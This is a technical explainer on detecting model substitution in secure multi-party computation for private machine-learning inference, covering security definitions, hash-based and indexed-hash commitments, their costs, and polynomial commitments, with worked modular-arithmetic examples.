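# Verifying which machine-learning model was actually run in secure multi-party computation

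## Why secure computation does not fix which model is used

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a branch of cryptography that studies protocols in which several parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only the agreed output. Andrew Yao posed the problem in 1982 with two millionaires who want to find out which is richer without revealing anything else about their wealth. According to *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018), a Danish auction of sugar-beet contracts is widely regarded as the first commercial use of MPC. Three parties ran the auction jointly so that farmers could bid without revealing their costs to Danisco, Denmark's only sugar-beet processor.

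Private inference applies the same idea to machine learning. One party owns a trained model, which consists of an architecture and a list of numbers called weights. Another party, the client, has an input such as a medical record or a prompt. The client receives a prediction without the owner seeing the input, and in many systems the client does not see the weights either.

The parties usually start with an agreed model in mind, meaning the exact architecture and weights that they or a certifier have chosen or that a contract specifies. Model substitution means running other weights, or another model, in its place. A suspicious client could ask to inspect an ordinary program, but private inference is designed to prevent inspection. *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (Liao, Li and Nadkarni, 2024) gives an example from training of the problem this causes. A skin-cancer detector treated ruler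 markings as a sign of melanoma because most photographs of malignant lesions contained a ruler. Anyone who may inspect the training images can spot this, but when the training runs under MPC nobody may inspect them, so the flaw remains.

### Who holds the weights

In the owner-and-client setting, the owner keeps the weights secret and the client keeps the input secret. *SecMoE* (2026) defines a private inference protocol as one in which a corrupted client learns nothing about the model and a corrupted server learns nothing about the input. In *FESC* (2026), only the client receives the output. The architecture is usually not secret. *ROSETTA* (2026), for example, assumes that both parties know it. The client therefore knows the network's size and how its layers connect, but not its weights.

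The shared-weights setting uses outside servers. *PUMA* (2023) has one model owner, one client and three computing parties. The owner splits the weights into random-looking pieces, and the client does the same with the input. The computing parties work on the pieces and send the result to the client. *FuseFSS* (2026) uses two servers that must not collude, and works with either secret-shared or public weights.

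With public weights, only the prompt is secret. Anyone may download the model, but few clients can run it. Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026) point out in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* that Llama 2-70B needs 140 GB on the client's own machine. Some systems for this setting use homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026), the client encrypts the prompt, the server runs the model on the ciphertext with its own plaintext copy of the weights, and the client decrypts the result. The client takes no part in running the model, so it must trust the server about which weights were used.

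Most research protects both the input and the model. In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) examined 62 private inference systems for transformers, the architecture behind large language models, and found that 49 hide both.

### One changed weight

The shared-weights setting uses secret sharing, which can be worked through by hand. For example, a model with two weights, (3, −2), and an input (4, 1) predicts 3·4 + (−2)·1 = 10. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 counts, and −2 is the same as 99. To share a number between servers A and B, its holder gives A a random value and gives B the number minus that value.

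| Secret | Share of A | Share of B | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| weight 3 | 40 | 64 | 3 |
| weight −2 | 17 | 82 | 99 |
| input 4 | 90 | 15 | 4 |
| input 1 | 30 | 72 | 1 |

Adding two secrets takes no communication, since each server adds its own shares, but multiplying them does. The standard method, which Liao and colleagues describe, uses a triplet prepared in advance: two random numbers and their product, say 5, 7 and 35, which the servers hold only as shares. To multiply 3 by 4, the servers publish the differences 3 − 5 = −2 and 4 − 7 = −3, which reveal nothing because nobody knows the 5 or the 7. Suppose A's share of 35 is 20 and B's is 15. Server A, whose shares of 3 and 4 are 40 and 90, computes (−3)·40 + (−2)·90 + 20, which is 23 modulo 101. Server B, whose shares are 64 and 15, computes (−3)·64 + (−2)·15 + 15, subtracts 6, the product of the two published differences, and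 gets 90. The two results add up to 113, which is 12 modulo 101. The servers then use a fresh triplet to get shares of (−2)·1, each server adds its two results, and the client combines the final shares to get 10.

Now suppose the owner cheats by entering (3, −1). The number −1 is the same as 100, so if A's share is again 17, B receives 83 instead of 82. B cannot detect the change from its share, because A's share is random and B's is therefore equally likely to be any of the 101 possible values, whatever the weight is. The servers carry out every later step correctly, and the client gets 11.

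A server can cause the same error even when the owner is honest. If B adds 1 to its share of the second weight, the secret goes up by 1, and the client again gets 11. Protocols can stop B, for example by giving every share to more than one party and having the parties compare copies. This check doesn't catch an owner who correctly splits the wrong weight, −1, because all the copies match.

### Why anyone would do it, and what protocols assume

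The most obvious motive for substituting a model is to save money. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a provider that accepts a request for a large model and answers with a smaller, weaker one. *NanoZK* (2026) lists two less noticeable ways to save, storing the weights at lower precision and returning cached answers. Audits of commercial services, some of them reviewed in *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), have found outputs that do not match the published weights. The money saved matters most where the server computes alone on public weights. In an interactive protocol, the amount of work depends on the shape of the network and hardly at all on the values of its weights, so an owner who swaps (3, −2) for (3, −1) saves nothing.

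An owner who switches models after a regulator has certified one as fair or safe is likely to want more accuracy. Agrawal, Bell and colleagues (2021), in *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security*, observe that fairness and safety constraints tend to lower accuracy, which gives the owner a reason to switch. In their experiment, changing one parameter was enough to make a fair model unfair and more accurate. Someone other than the owner may also sabotage the model. *DiFR* (2025) mentions tampering that subtly alters outputs, and Zhou and colleagues include attackers who control the model files before the provider loads them, in which case the provider may be deceived as well as the client.

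Whether a protocol addresses any of this depends on the adversary it assumes, meaning whoever controls the dishonest parties. A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it sees. A malicious adversary may deviate from the protocol in any way. A covert adversary deviates only if the risk of being caught is low enough, so a protocol against it has to catch cheaters with some fixed probability. Under publicly verifiable covert (PVC) security, catching a cheater also gives the victim evidence that convinces third parties.

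Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues examined, 55 assume semi-honest parties, 4 defend against malicious ones, and 3 are unclear. Haagh, Karbyshev and colleagues (2018) state in *Computer-aided proofs for multiparty computation with active security* that a semi-honest party must use its designated input. Most private inference systems therefore assume that the owner does not substitute a different model. This assumption is fragile because an owner who substitutes (3, −1) for the designated model and then sends every message as prescribed looks the same from outside as an honest one.

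Some researchers still defend the assumption that providers follow the protocol. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) argues that cloud providers have economic and reputational reasons to follow the protocols they deploy, which makes arbitrary deviation unlikely in practice. This is plausible for a large company that others can check, but a swap harms a provider's reputation only if somebody can detect it, and the client who reads 11 sees no sign of one. Pal and colleagues also point to decentralised markets, where anyone with spare hardware can sell inference and strict vetting is often missing. Agrawal and colleagues start from the same concern for reputation but draw a more useful conclusion, that a moderate chance of exposure may be enough to deter cheating. Suppose a swap gains the owner g, and exposure, which has probability p, loses the owner L. Honesty is then the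 better choice when p·L is greater than g, which cannot happen if p is zero, however large L is.

Requiring malicious security everywhere would not solve the problem. It would also add overhead, and De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) name high overhead, especially in the malicious setting, as one reason MPC has seen limited use. *Fusion* (2022) noted that the few earlier studies of malicious servers dealt with servers that break the protocol and ignored those that simply supply a low-quality model. Malicious security leaves this gap because of what cryptographers mean by "secure".

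### What malicious security promises

Cryptographers define security by comparing the real world with an ideal one, where a completely trusted party receives everyone's inputs in private, computes the function, and returns the outputs. The real world has only the protocol, with no trusted party. The protocol is secure if whatever an adversary can bring about in the real world, some adversary could also bring about in the ideal one. Cryptographers use this comparison rather than a list of forbidden attacks because nobody would know when the list was complete.

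For private inference, let F(W, x) be the prediction of model W on input x. A protocol is secure against a malicious owner if, for every strategy the owner might use, there is an algorithm, called the simulator, that plays the owner's part in the ideal world. The simulator gives some model W to the trusted party, which returns F(W, x) to the client. For every client input x, what the owner sees and what the client receives must be practically indistinguishable from what they see and receive in the real protocol. Cryptographers prove this by showing how the simulator can extract from the owner's real messages a W that accounts for their effect.

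That statement does not mention the agreed model. The definition covers every input of the honest client and lets W be anything. Evans and colleagues remark that one could also specify intended inputs for corrupt parties, but that these would be mere "suggestions". In the example, the owner submits (3, −1), the client submits (4, 1), and the trusted party correctly computes 11. A real protocol that outputs 11 matches the ideal world, so its security proof is sound even though the client gets the wrong prediction. The ideal model in *Secure Multiparty Computation with Partial Fairness* (2010) explicitly lets corrupted parties send either the input they received or any other input of the same length.

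Malicious security is still worth having. If the client receives a result, it is the true output of some model, and the owner had to fix that model without knowing the client's input. The owner cannot see (4, 1) first and then choose weights to suit it. Haagh and colleagues used a computer to check a proof of malicious security for a protocol in which the other parties' shares determine each participant's input by the end of the opening phase. Malicious security does not control which input a participant brings, or whether it brings the same one next time. Because the owner knows who the client is, it can run (3, −2) for the regulator and (3, −1) for everybody else.

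*Quantum And Relativistic Protocols For Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2009) considers a stricter ideal world, in which the trusted party sees everything a participant holds and extracts the correct input itself, so nobody could lie about a bank balance, for example. It then turns to a weaker ideal that lets participants replace their inputs, because some attacks are impossible to avoid. No protocol can read a balance that its owner does not enter. Unlike the bank balance, a model may have been examined earlier, and *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) uses this for audits. Because parties might alter their inputs between training, prediction and audit, its trusted party keeps the models and predictions in memory from one phase to the next. A protocol that matches this ideal has to enforce consistency with that record.

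### Four guarantees that people confuse

"Verifiable inference" can mean that the system used the agreed weights, that it performed the computation correctly, that the model has a certified property, or that the client received the output unaltered. A system can provide any one of these guarantees without the others.

An owner who enters (3, −1) instead of the agreed weights breaks the agreement, even though the computation on those weights is correct. A server can also compute incorrectly on the agreed weights, for example by skipping the second multiplication to save work and returning 12. Malicious security rules out the skipped multiplication but still allows the owner to change a weight. Publishing a fingerprint of the weights does not by itself prevent either problem.

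A certified property is a claim about what a model does, such as treating two groups of applicants alike. Lycklama and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which a regulator examines the model and signs a short value that represents it. A proof that a prediction used the signed weights then shows that the certificate applies to that prediction, but the certificate is only as good as the examination behind it. They note that checks before deployment cover only problems that people already know to look for. A property such as fairness also does not identify the model, because a model other than the one in the contract might be just as fair.

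Delivery of the output is the easiest step to overlook. When the client reassembles the answer itself, a maliciously secure protocol typically offers security with abort, so the client gets either the correct output for the inputs used or an error. No definition covers what a corrupt party later tells other people because, as Evans and colleagues state, a malicious party can output whatever it likes. If a bank receives the credit score and passes it on to the applicant, the bank can report a different score.

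Published definitions cover different combinations of these guarantees. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to prove that a provider's computation is consistent with a committed configuration, including the weights, number formats and hidden prompts, and that it produced the visible response. The proof tolerates a small share of steps that break the rules, up to public thresholds, and makes no claim about fairness or safety. Zhou and colleagues define "service integrity" by outputs. For every request x in a workload, the served model's distribution of answers must lie within a distance ε of the contracted model's, where ε allows for harmless numerical differences between machines. (A second condition requires an honest bill.) Different weights that give similar answers would satisfy the output condition. For example, the weights (3, −2) and (3, −1) give identical predictions on inputs whose second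 entry is 0, so swapping them would not count as a violation over a workload of such inputs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has a narrower aim, "other-model soundness", which means that the client can detect a model whose behaviour differs substantially from the intended one.

Privacy is separate from verifiability. NanoZK hides the weights from whoever checks its proofs but does not hide the prompt from the provider. SIGMA, a private inference system that Gupta and colleagues treat as the previous state of the art, hides the prompt but provides no verifiability. *Maverick* (2026) can verify with or without hiding the input.

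### Commitments, hashes and zero-knowledge proofs

A client who may not see the weights needs a stand-in for them, such as a cryptographic commitment, which is a short value that fixes a secret without revealing it. A commitment must be binding, so that its maker cannot later claim a different secret, and hiding, so that nobody can work out the secret from it. Evans and colleagues describe the ideal version as a trusted party that takes a message from one side, tells the other side only "committed", and reveals the message when the sender says so.

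A commitment is usually built from a hash function, which turns a string of any length into a short one of fixed length. A hash function is collision resistant if nobody can, in practice, find two different strings with the same hash. This property makes the commitment binding, but hashing alone does not hide a secret that is easy to guess. Two weights modulo 101 allow only 10,201 models, so a curious client could hash them all and see which one matches. The owner therefore attaches a long random string to the weights before hashing and keeps that string secret.

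Opening the commitment would settle any dispute but reveal the model, so private inference needs a way to check the model without opening it. The check must also cover the model entered into the computation, because an owner can publish a commitment to (3, −2) in March and enter (3, −1) in April without violating the commitment's binding property. Agrawal and colleagues extend the joint computation so that it gives the client both the prediction and a value to compare with the commitment.

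The other route is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement would be "I know weights that match this commitment, and on this input they give this output". In NanoZK, the provider publishes a commitment to its weights. An auditor supplies an input and receives an output with one proof for each layer of the network. The auditor accepts only if every proof checks against the commitment and the layers link up from input to output.

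## Proofs about hash commitments checked inside the computation

A certified prediction comes with assurance that a regulator has examined the model behind it. The owner first makes a hash commitment to the model. The owner and the regulator then run a joint computation that tests the model, for example for fairness, and confirms that the commitment matches it. If the model passes, the regulator digitally signs the commitment with a secret key only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. For each later prediction, the owner enters the model again and the client enters its input. The joint computation returns the prediction and a hash of whatever model the owner entered, and the client accepts the prediction only if this hash matches the signed commitment.

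Suppose the regulator has signed a commitment to the weights (3, −2) and the owner later enters (3, −1). The client still receives the wrong prediction, 11, but the accompanying hash does not match the signed commitment, so the client rejects the prediction. This works only because the joint computation calculates the hash from the same secret values it uses for the prediction.

Segal, Adi and colleagues argue in *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (2020) that an owner can get a client to accept an uncertified model only by forging the regulator's signature or finding two models with the same hash. Nobody knows a practical way to do either with the standard schemes. The argument assumes that the joint computation is correct, because an owner who could tamper with it might make it return the old hash with a prediction from new weights. The protocol therefore has to be secure against a malicious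 owner, or at least a covert one, and most private inference systems are not.

An owner may also hold certificates for several models, so a client whose contract names one model must check that the hash matches the one in the contract.

### The first two designs

In *Blind Justice* (2018), Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues hashed a model inside MPC to certify it, and to their knowledge they were the first to do so. In their design, a lender decides on a mortgage application in the ordinary way, and an applicant who doubts the decision can ask the regulator to verify it. The lender and the regulator then run a joint computation that hashes the lender's model with SHA-256. If the hash matches the certified one, the computation then compares the model's prediction with the decision the applicant received.

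This check also covers the delivery of the output, since it starts from the decision the applicant received. But it depends on complaints. If a swapped model changes one decision in 20, and one in 50 affected applicants complains, only one decision in 1,000 exposes the swap.

Kilbertus and colleagues implemented the fairness test and the training of fair models, and timed both on a laptop. For logistic regression models with 7 to 62 input features, the fairness test took between 250 and 827 milliseconds. They did not time the hashing, but cited earlier work that put it at a fraction of a second. Their security proposition covers training with semi-honest parties, so it does not apply to an owner who tampers with the hash computation.

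Segal and colleagues move the check into every prediction and assume a malicious owner. They use SHA-3, a newer standard, in a Merkle tree. The computation hashes each block of the model, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value is left. The regulator signs this value together with the definition of fairness, the permitted gap between groups and the confidence level, so the client knows what the certificate covers. The scheme omits the random string that usually hides a committed value, because Segal and colleagues consider a real model too unpredictable to guess.

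Their experiments evaluate the regulator's test, not the hashing. The test measures the largest difference in error rate between any two groups of people. When it allowed a difference of up to 5 percentage points and required 95% confidence, the models for only two of six datasets passed. On one collection of face photographs, the measured difference was 4.9 points, but the smaller group had just 559 samples, far too few to rule out a true difference above 5. A regulator may therefore lack the data to certify a fair model, however good the cryptography is.

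### What the hash costs

In MPC on bits, most of the work goes into AND gates, which output 1 only if both input bits are 1. XOR gates, which output 1 if their two input bits differ, take little work. The core function of SHA-3 takes 1,600 bits and contains 38,400 AND gates, or 24 per bit. The Merkle tree doubles this to 48. Agrawal and colleagues use sequential SHA3-256 as their baseline. Each run of the core function then takes in 1,088 new bits, so it uses about 35 AND gates per bit. A model with a million 32-bit weights has 32 million bits, so hashing it takes about 1.1 billion AND gates, and the parties have to repeat this for every certified prediction.

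Segal and colleagues estimated that hashing would add only about 25% to the computation needed for a prediction. By their count, multiplying a 32-bit weight by a 32-bit value and adding the result to the running total takes at least 191 AND gates per bit of the weight, compared with 48 for the hash. This assumes that the parties also run the neural network as a circuit of AND and XOR gates. Segal and colleagues acknowledge that hashing makes up a larger share of the total in protocols designed for inference, because those protocols are more efficient.

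Some hash functions are designed to use fewer AND gates. LowMCHash-256 needs about 14 per bit, but it is much newer than SHA-3, and cryptanalysts have found attacks on the cipher it is based on.

### Indexed hash functions

A protocol with publicly verifiable covert security catches a cheating owner with a fixed probability, such as one half. Combining it with a hash that practically never fails wastes computation, because the owner would attack the protocol instead. Agrawal and colleagues therefore designed a hash that misses some swaps but needs far fewer AND gates. The hash depends on a secret index that the client chooses.

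The procedure has the following steps:

1. The owner splits the model into blocks of b bits. For each index on a public list, it reduces every block to a single bit, joins these bits into a short string called the digest, and hashes the digest together with the index and a secret random string.
2. The owner signs and publishes the resulting list of hashes, one per index. This list is the commitment.
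3. At prediction time the client secretly picks an index. The joint computation reduces and hashes the model that the owner enters, using that index, and gives the client the result.
4. The client compares the result with the corresponding entry in the published list.

The resource-intensive hash function now runs on the digest, which is b times shorter than the model. It still has to run inside the computation, because the unhashed digest would reveal information about the weights.

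The remaining choice is a rule for reducing a block to one bit. In construction 1, the computation takes the AND of each bit of the block with the corresponding bit of the index and outputs the parity of the result, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. For example, the block 1011 and the index 0110 give 0010, which has parity 1.

| Block that the owner enters | Block AND index | Parity | Outcome |
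|---|---|---|---|
| 1011 (committed) | 0010 | 1 | match |
| 1001 | 0000 | 0 | swap caught |
| 0011 | 0010 | 1 | swap missed |

The block 1001 differs from 1011 in the third bit, where the index has a 1, so the parity changes. The block 0011 differs in the first bit, where the index has a 0, so the parity stays the same. In general, the parity changes if the index has a 1 at an odd number of the altered positions. For any given change, this is true of exactly half of the indices, here 8 out of 16. Since the owner does not know which index the client picked, it cannot choose a change that is sure to go unnoticed.

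Construction 1 uses one AND gate per bit. Construction 2 halves this by feeding two bits of the model into each gate. It takes the XOR of the block with the index, then the AND of each pair of neighbouring bits, then the parity of the results. With the same block and index, the XOR is 1101, the two pairs give 1 and 0, and the parity is 1. Without the XOR, the owner could change the pair 10 to 00 with no risk of detection, because the AND is 0 in both cases.

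Agrawal and colleagues prove that half of the indices still detect any given change. Suppose the owner alters the first pair. After the XOR with a random index, the committed pair becomes 11 with probability 1/4, and so does the altered pair. No index turns both into 11, so their ANDs differ with probability 1/2. The index bits for the other pairs are independent of those for the first, so the overall parity also changes with probability 1/2.

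Construction 2 requires too long a list of hashes. An index has as many bits as a block, so the owner must publish 2^b hashes, one for each index. Getting below one AND gate per bit with SHA3-256 as the final hash takes blocks of about 70 bits, and nobody can publish 2^70 hashes. Construction 3 uses short indices and expands each one into a b-bit mask with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that turns a short seed into a long random-looking string. The list then covers only a sample of the possible masks, and slightly more than half of the masks in that sample may fail to detect a given change.

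The formal guarantee allows for this. Let q be a fraction between 1/2 and 1. Construction 3 is q-collision bounded, which means that nobody can feasibly find two different models whose hashes agree on more than a fraction q of the indices, unless they can also find a collision in the underlying hash function. With the generator modelled as a random function, this holds except with probability 2^−σ as long as the number of indices is at least

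(σ + b + 1) / (2(q − 1/2)²).

Longer blocks need more indices because there are more possible changes to detect, and the number also rises quickly as q approaches 1/2. Agrawal and colleagues chose σ = 40, q = 5/8 and blocks of 1,024 bits. The formula then gives 1,065 × 32 = 34,080 indices, and the list of hashes takes up 1.09 MB regardless of the model's size. The owner must not choose the generator, since it could pick one with a weakness that only it knows. Checking a particular generator is as hard as a problem cryptographers believe is intractable.

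Reducing the 32-million-bit model to 31,250 digest bits takes 16 million AND gates, and hashing those bits takes about 1.1 million more. Hashing the whole model would take 1.1 billion.

### The odds of catching a swap

If the owner built the list honestly, setting q = 5/8 means that a swap goes undetected for at most five in eight indices, so the client catches it with a probability of at least 3/8. A dishonest owner could fill some entries with hashes of one model and the rest with hashes of another, so that each model matches part of the list. Agrawal and colleagues show that, for any two models, the probabilities of catching them add up to at least 3/8. At most one model can therefore have a probability below 3/16, so the guaranteed probability of catching an owner who swaps models falls to 3/16.

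A regulator that is allowed to see the weights can restore the higher figure by recomputing the list itself. Otherwise, it would have to recompute the list in a joint computation, where 34,080 hashes at half an AND gate per bit each come to about 17,000 gates per bit.

Repeated cheating is much more likely to be detected. If the owner swaps the model in ten sessions and the client picks a fresh index each time, the probability of at least one detection is 1 − (5/8)^10, or 99.1%. With the lower deterrent it is 1 − (13/16)^10, or 87.5%. An owner who cheats only once, against a single applicant, will probably escape detection. The earlier condition that p·L must exceed g therefore requires the owner's loss from exposure to be at least 2.7 times the gain from one swap, or 5.3 times with the lower deterrent.

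The figure of 3/8 is the worst case for small, targeted changes, such as one within a single block of 32 weights. An owner who substitutes retrained or more coarsely rounded weights changes almost every block, and the swap goes unnoticed only if the index misses all of these changes. If ten blocks have unrelated changes, only about one index in a thousand misses them all. The method is therefore much better at detecting wholesale replacement than a change to one weight, which can be enough to make a fair model unfair.

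A client that detects cheating also needs evidence of it. During the protocol, the owner receives a scrambled version of the client's result and signs it without learning the index, so it cannot choose to sign only favourable results. If the result differs from the published list, the client holds two contradictory signed statements and can show them to a regulator or a court. A client cannot fabricate such evidence against an honest owner without forging a signature. The owner can still refuse to sign or stop responding, in which case the outcome counts as inconclusive and the client has neither a valid prediction nor proof of cheating.

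Under covert security, the client's privacy also depends on deterring the owner from tampering. In the experiments, the protocol that runs the joint computation has a 50% chance of catching an owner who tampers with it. An owner who escapes detection can learn the client's input and choose the client's output. This risk matters more for a medical record than for a film recommendation.

### Measured costs and large models

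Agrawal and colleagues implemented construction 3 and ran it between two cloud servers in the same region, connected at 1.7 GB per second. Their headline result, for the largest input, is that checking the commitment is 60 times faster than with SHA3-256 and takes 36 times less communication. They extrapolated the SHA3-256 costs for that input from smaller runs.

| Model size in bits | Number of 32-bit weights | Indexed hash (MB sent) | SHA3-256 (MB sent) | Reduction |
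|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^14 | 512 | 2.51 | 19.93 | 8× |
| 2^18 | 8,192 | 10.90 | 300.34 | 28× |
| 2^22 | 131,072 | 141.25 | 4,805.39 | 34× |
| 2^26 | 2.1 million | 2,169.02 | 76,900 (extrapolated) | 35× |
| 2^30 | 33.6 million | 34,022.77 | 1,230,200 (extrapolated) | 36× |

In the largest comparison measured in full, at 2^22 bits, the indexed hash took 2.67 seconds and SHA3-256 took 133.23 seconds, about 50 times as long. The extrapolation to larger inputs looks safe because the cost of SHA3-256 grows in proportion to input size.

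At the largest size, the number of AND gates falls by a factor of 70, about twice the factor for communication. Communication probably falls less because the experiments used garbled circuits, a form of MPC in which one party encrypts the circuit gate by gate. The measurements fit about 32 bytes of communication per AND gate plus 16 bytes to encode each input bit. With half a gate per bit, encoding the weights makes up half of the traffic. A system that also computes the prediction with a garbled circuit has to send those encodings anyway, so the check might add only about half the amount in the table.

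The same proportionality gives an estimate for language models. The largest run sent about 32 bytes per bit of the model. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, so one check would send about 3.5 TB, roughly 250 times the size of the model. It would take about 17 hours on the same machines. With 32-bit weights, the check would send 7 TB. With SHA3-256, it would send almost 130 TB even for the 16-bit version.

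The method suits small models, such as those used for credit scoring. A logistic regression with 62 weights is below the smallest size in the table, and the check takes less than a tenth of a second. No client can check a large model for every prompt, so the parties would have to check the weights once and reuse them for many prompts, in a protocol that prevents the owner or the servers from altering them in between. Spread over 10,000 prompts, 3.5 TB is still about 350 MB per prompt.

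Preparing the commitment is less of an obstacle because the owner does it once, outside MPC. For 2^30 bits, it took 5.9 hours in a single Python process. Agrawal and colleagues expect it to take less than three minutes with 128 threads. At that rate, the 7-billion-parameter model would take roughly five hours.

### How few AND gates could suffice

A better hash function would not reduce these numbers by much, because Agrawal and colleagues also prove lower bounds. If the model has n bits and the hash has m, any secure indexed hash needs at least (n − m)/2 non-linear gates, such as AND gates. Construction 3 is therefore close to the minimum when the hash is much shorter than the model.

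The proof shows how the model's owner can cheat if there are fewer gates. XOR gates are linear, so the bits of the model affect each wire that enters an AND gate through a simple parity, until other AND gates intervene. A circuit with d AND gates has 2d such wires, plus m output wires. The owner looks for a change to the model that leaves all of these parities unchanged, which gives 2d + m linear equations in n unknown bits. If 2d + m is less than n, there are more unknowns than equations, so simple algebra yields a change that satisfies them all. Every AND gate then receives the same inputs as before, whatever the index, so the hash stays the same and the client cannot detect the change.

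An ordinary hash function, which has no secret index, needs at least n − m AND gates, or about one per bit. The owner knows everything that enters the circuit, so it can fix an AND gate's output by holding one input at 0, which takes one equation per gate instead of two. The client's secret index therefore halves the minimum number of AND gates.

A long hash would not help much either. If the hash hides the model, an indexed hash needs at least n/5 non-linear gates and an ordinary one at least n/3. For the 7-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights, even the n/5 bound is more than 22 billion AND gates per check.

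Processing each gate more efficiently would help, and researchers are still making progress on this. *Actively secure half gates with minimum overhead* (2025) reduces the total communication of a maliciously secure garbled circuit to 2κ + ρ + 5 bits per AND gate, where κ and ρ are security parameters. For the common choices κ = 128 and ρ = 40, this is 301 bits, or about 38 bytes. The 56 billion gates of an indexed hash would then take about 2.1 TB, excluding the communication needed to encode the weights. The client's privacy would no longer depend on deterrence, but the size of the problem would stay the same.

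### Raising the odds to near certainty

A client that wants more than a 3/8 chance of catching a swap can repeat the check with several indices. Reducing the chance of missing a swap to below 2^−40, about one in a trillion, takes 59 repetitions. Each repetition uses half an AND gate per bit, so the total is about 30 gates per bit, only slightly fewer than the 35 that SHA3-256 uses.

Agrawal and colleagues propose a more efficient method that uses an error-detecting code, which adds redundant bits to the model so that even the smallest change alters many parts of the encoded version. The joint computation encodes the model, splits the result into parts, and checks each part with its own index. A change to one weight therefore goes undetected only if it passes the checks for dozens of indices. The encoding needs only XOR gates, and the redundancy becomes negligible for very large models, so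 the number of AND gates needed again approaches half a gate per bit. The check is reliable enough for malicious security, even if the owner built the list dishonestly.

They did not test this method, which they describe as "mostly of theoretical relevance at the moment". They were confident that it would not beat ordinary hash functions for models of a million bits, but believed that it would at a billion bits with well-chosen parameters. Much of the difference comes from the redundancy that the encoding adds, which makes a million-bit model about 17 times longer with the parameters in their proof.

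### Arithmetic circuits and newer hash functions

Many inference protocols compute with whole numbers modulo a prime instead of bits, as in the example modulo 101. For these, Agrawal and colleagues give a construction 4, in which the index i is itself a number. The digest of a block of two weights y₁ and y₂ is (i + y₁)(i² + y₂), and longer blocks add more products of this form with higher powers of i. With the committed weights (3, −2) and the index 5, the digest is 8 × 23 = 184, which is 83 modulo 101. If the owner enters (3, −1) instead, the digest is 8 × 24 = 192, which is 91 modulo 101, so the client catches the swap. The two digests differ by i + 3, which is zero modulo 101 only when i is 98, so the client catches this swap for 100 of the 101 possible indices.

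In general, at most b indices miss any given change to the model. With blocks of 1,024 weights and 34,080 indices, the client would have at least a 97% chance of catching a swap if the owner built the list honestly, and about half that chance otherwise. The check takes half a multiplication per weight instead of half an AND gate per bit, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 3.5 billion multiplications. If two servers multiply with prepared triplets, each publishes two numbers per multiplication. With 8-byte numbers, each would send about 56 GB, not counting what it takes to prepare the triplets and guard against malicious servers. This is far below the terabytes of the Boolean version, but Agrawal and colleagues report no timings for construction 4.

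The digest still needs a conventional hash at the end, and recent work has concentrated on hash functions that suit arithmetic circuits. Adomnicăi (2025), in *Towards Practical Multi-Party Hash Chains using Arithmetization-Oriented Primitives*, notes that the many non-linear gates of SHA-2 and SHA-3 make it impractical to compute long chains of hashes in MPC, and evaluates the Poseidon2 family of hash functions as an alternative. Such functions keep the number of multiplications low, but Boeuf and Perrin (2025), in *ALFOMs and the Moirai*, point out that this design makes them more vulnerable to algebraic attacks, in which the attacker writes the function as a system of equations and solves it. An owner who could find collisions this way could swap models undetected, so a commitment that has to last for years needs a conservative hash function. In an indexed scheme, this adds little computation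 because the final hash processes only the short digest.

*t*-wise independent hash functions may improve the digest step. When such a function is picked at random, its outputs on any *t* distinct inputs are independent and uniformly random. *Fast Bounded-Independence Functions and Their Duals* (2026) constructs such functions with low circuit size and low algebraic degree for fixed *t*, and both affect the efficiency of MPC. Choosing *t* = 2 is enough to catch a fixed change with high probability if the output is long enough and the client picks the function after the owner has settled on a model. These functions could therefore replace the digest step but not the final hash, because an owner who knows the function in advance may be able to find two models with the same output.

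## Proofs about algebraic commitments and authenticated inputs

Algebraic commitments avoid most of the non-linear gates that make hashing a model inside MPC slow. The servers treat the secret-shared weights as the coefficients of a polynomial, compute its value at one random point, and check the result against the polynomial the owner committed to. To compute the value, each server only multiplies its own shares by public numbers and adds the results, which takes no communication.

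For the weights (3, −2), the polynomial is 3 − 2z. Suppose the random point is 5, where the polynomial equals −7, or 94 modulo 101. In the earlier example, server A held 40 and 17 as its shares of the weights, and server B held 64 and 82. A computes 40 + 5·17, which is 24 modulo 101. B computes 64 + 5·82, which is 70, and the two results add up to 94. If the owner had entered (3, −1), B would hold 83 instead of 82 and get 75, so the sum would be 99.

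Two different models can agree at some points, but only at a few. If w and v are different lists of n weights, the difference between their polynomials is

(w₁ − v₁) + (w₂ − v₂)z + … + (wₙ − vₙ)zⁿ⁻¹.

At least one of these coefficients is not zero, so the polynomial has at most n − 1 roots in a field, which is a number system that allows division by anything except zero. If the servers pick the point at random from a field of p elements, the two models agree there with probability at most (n − 1)/p. This bound is 1/101 in the example. For 7 billion weights and a field of about 2^255 elements, it is roughly 2^−222, or one in 10^67.

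An owner who knew the point in advance could enter different weights and still pass the check. For example, the weights (−2, −1) also give −7 at the point 5. The servers therefore draw the point only after the owner has entered its weights. The lower bound on AND gates for indexed hashes does not apply here, because the point is public by then and multiplying a secret weight by a public number is a linear step.

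### Committing to a polynomial

The owner needs a commitment that lets it prove the value of its polynomial g at an evaluation point chosen later. KZG commitments, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, use points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can multiply such a point h by a number, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. A setup procedure picks a secret number α and publishes α·h, α²·h and so on. The owner combines these with its weights to compute the commitment, a single curve point g(α)·h, without learning α.

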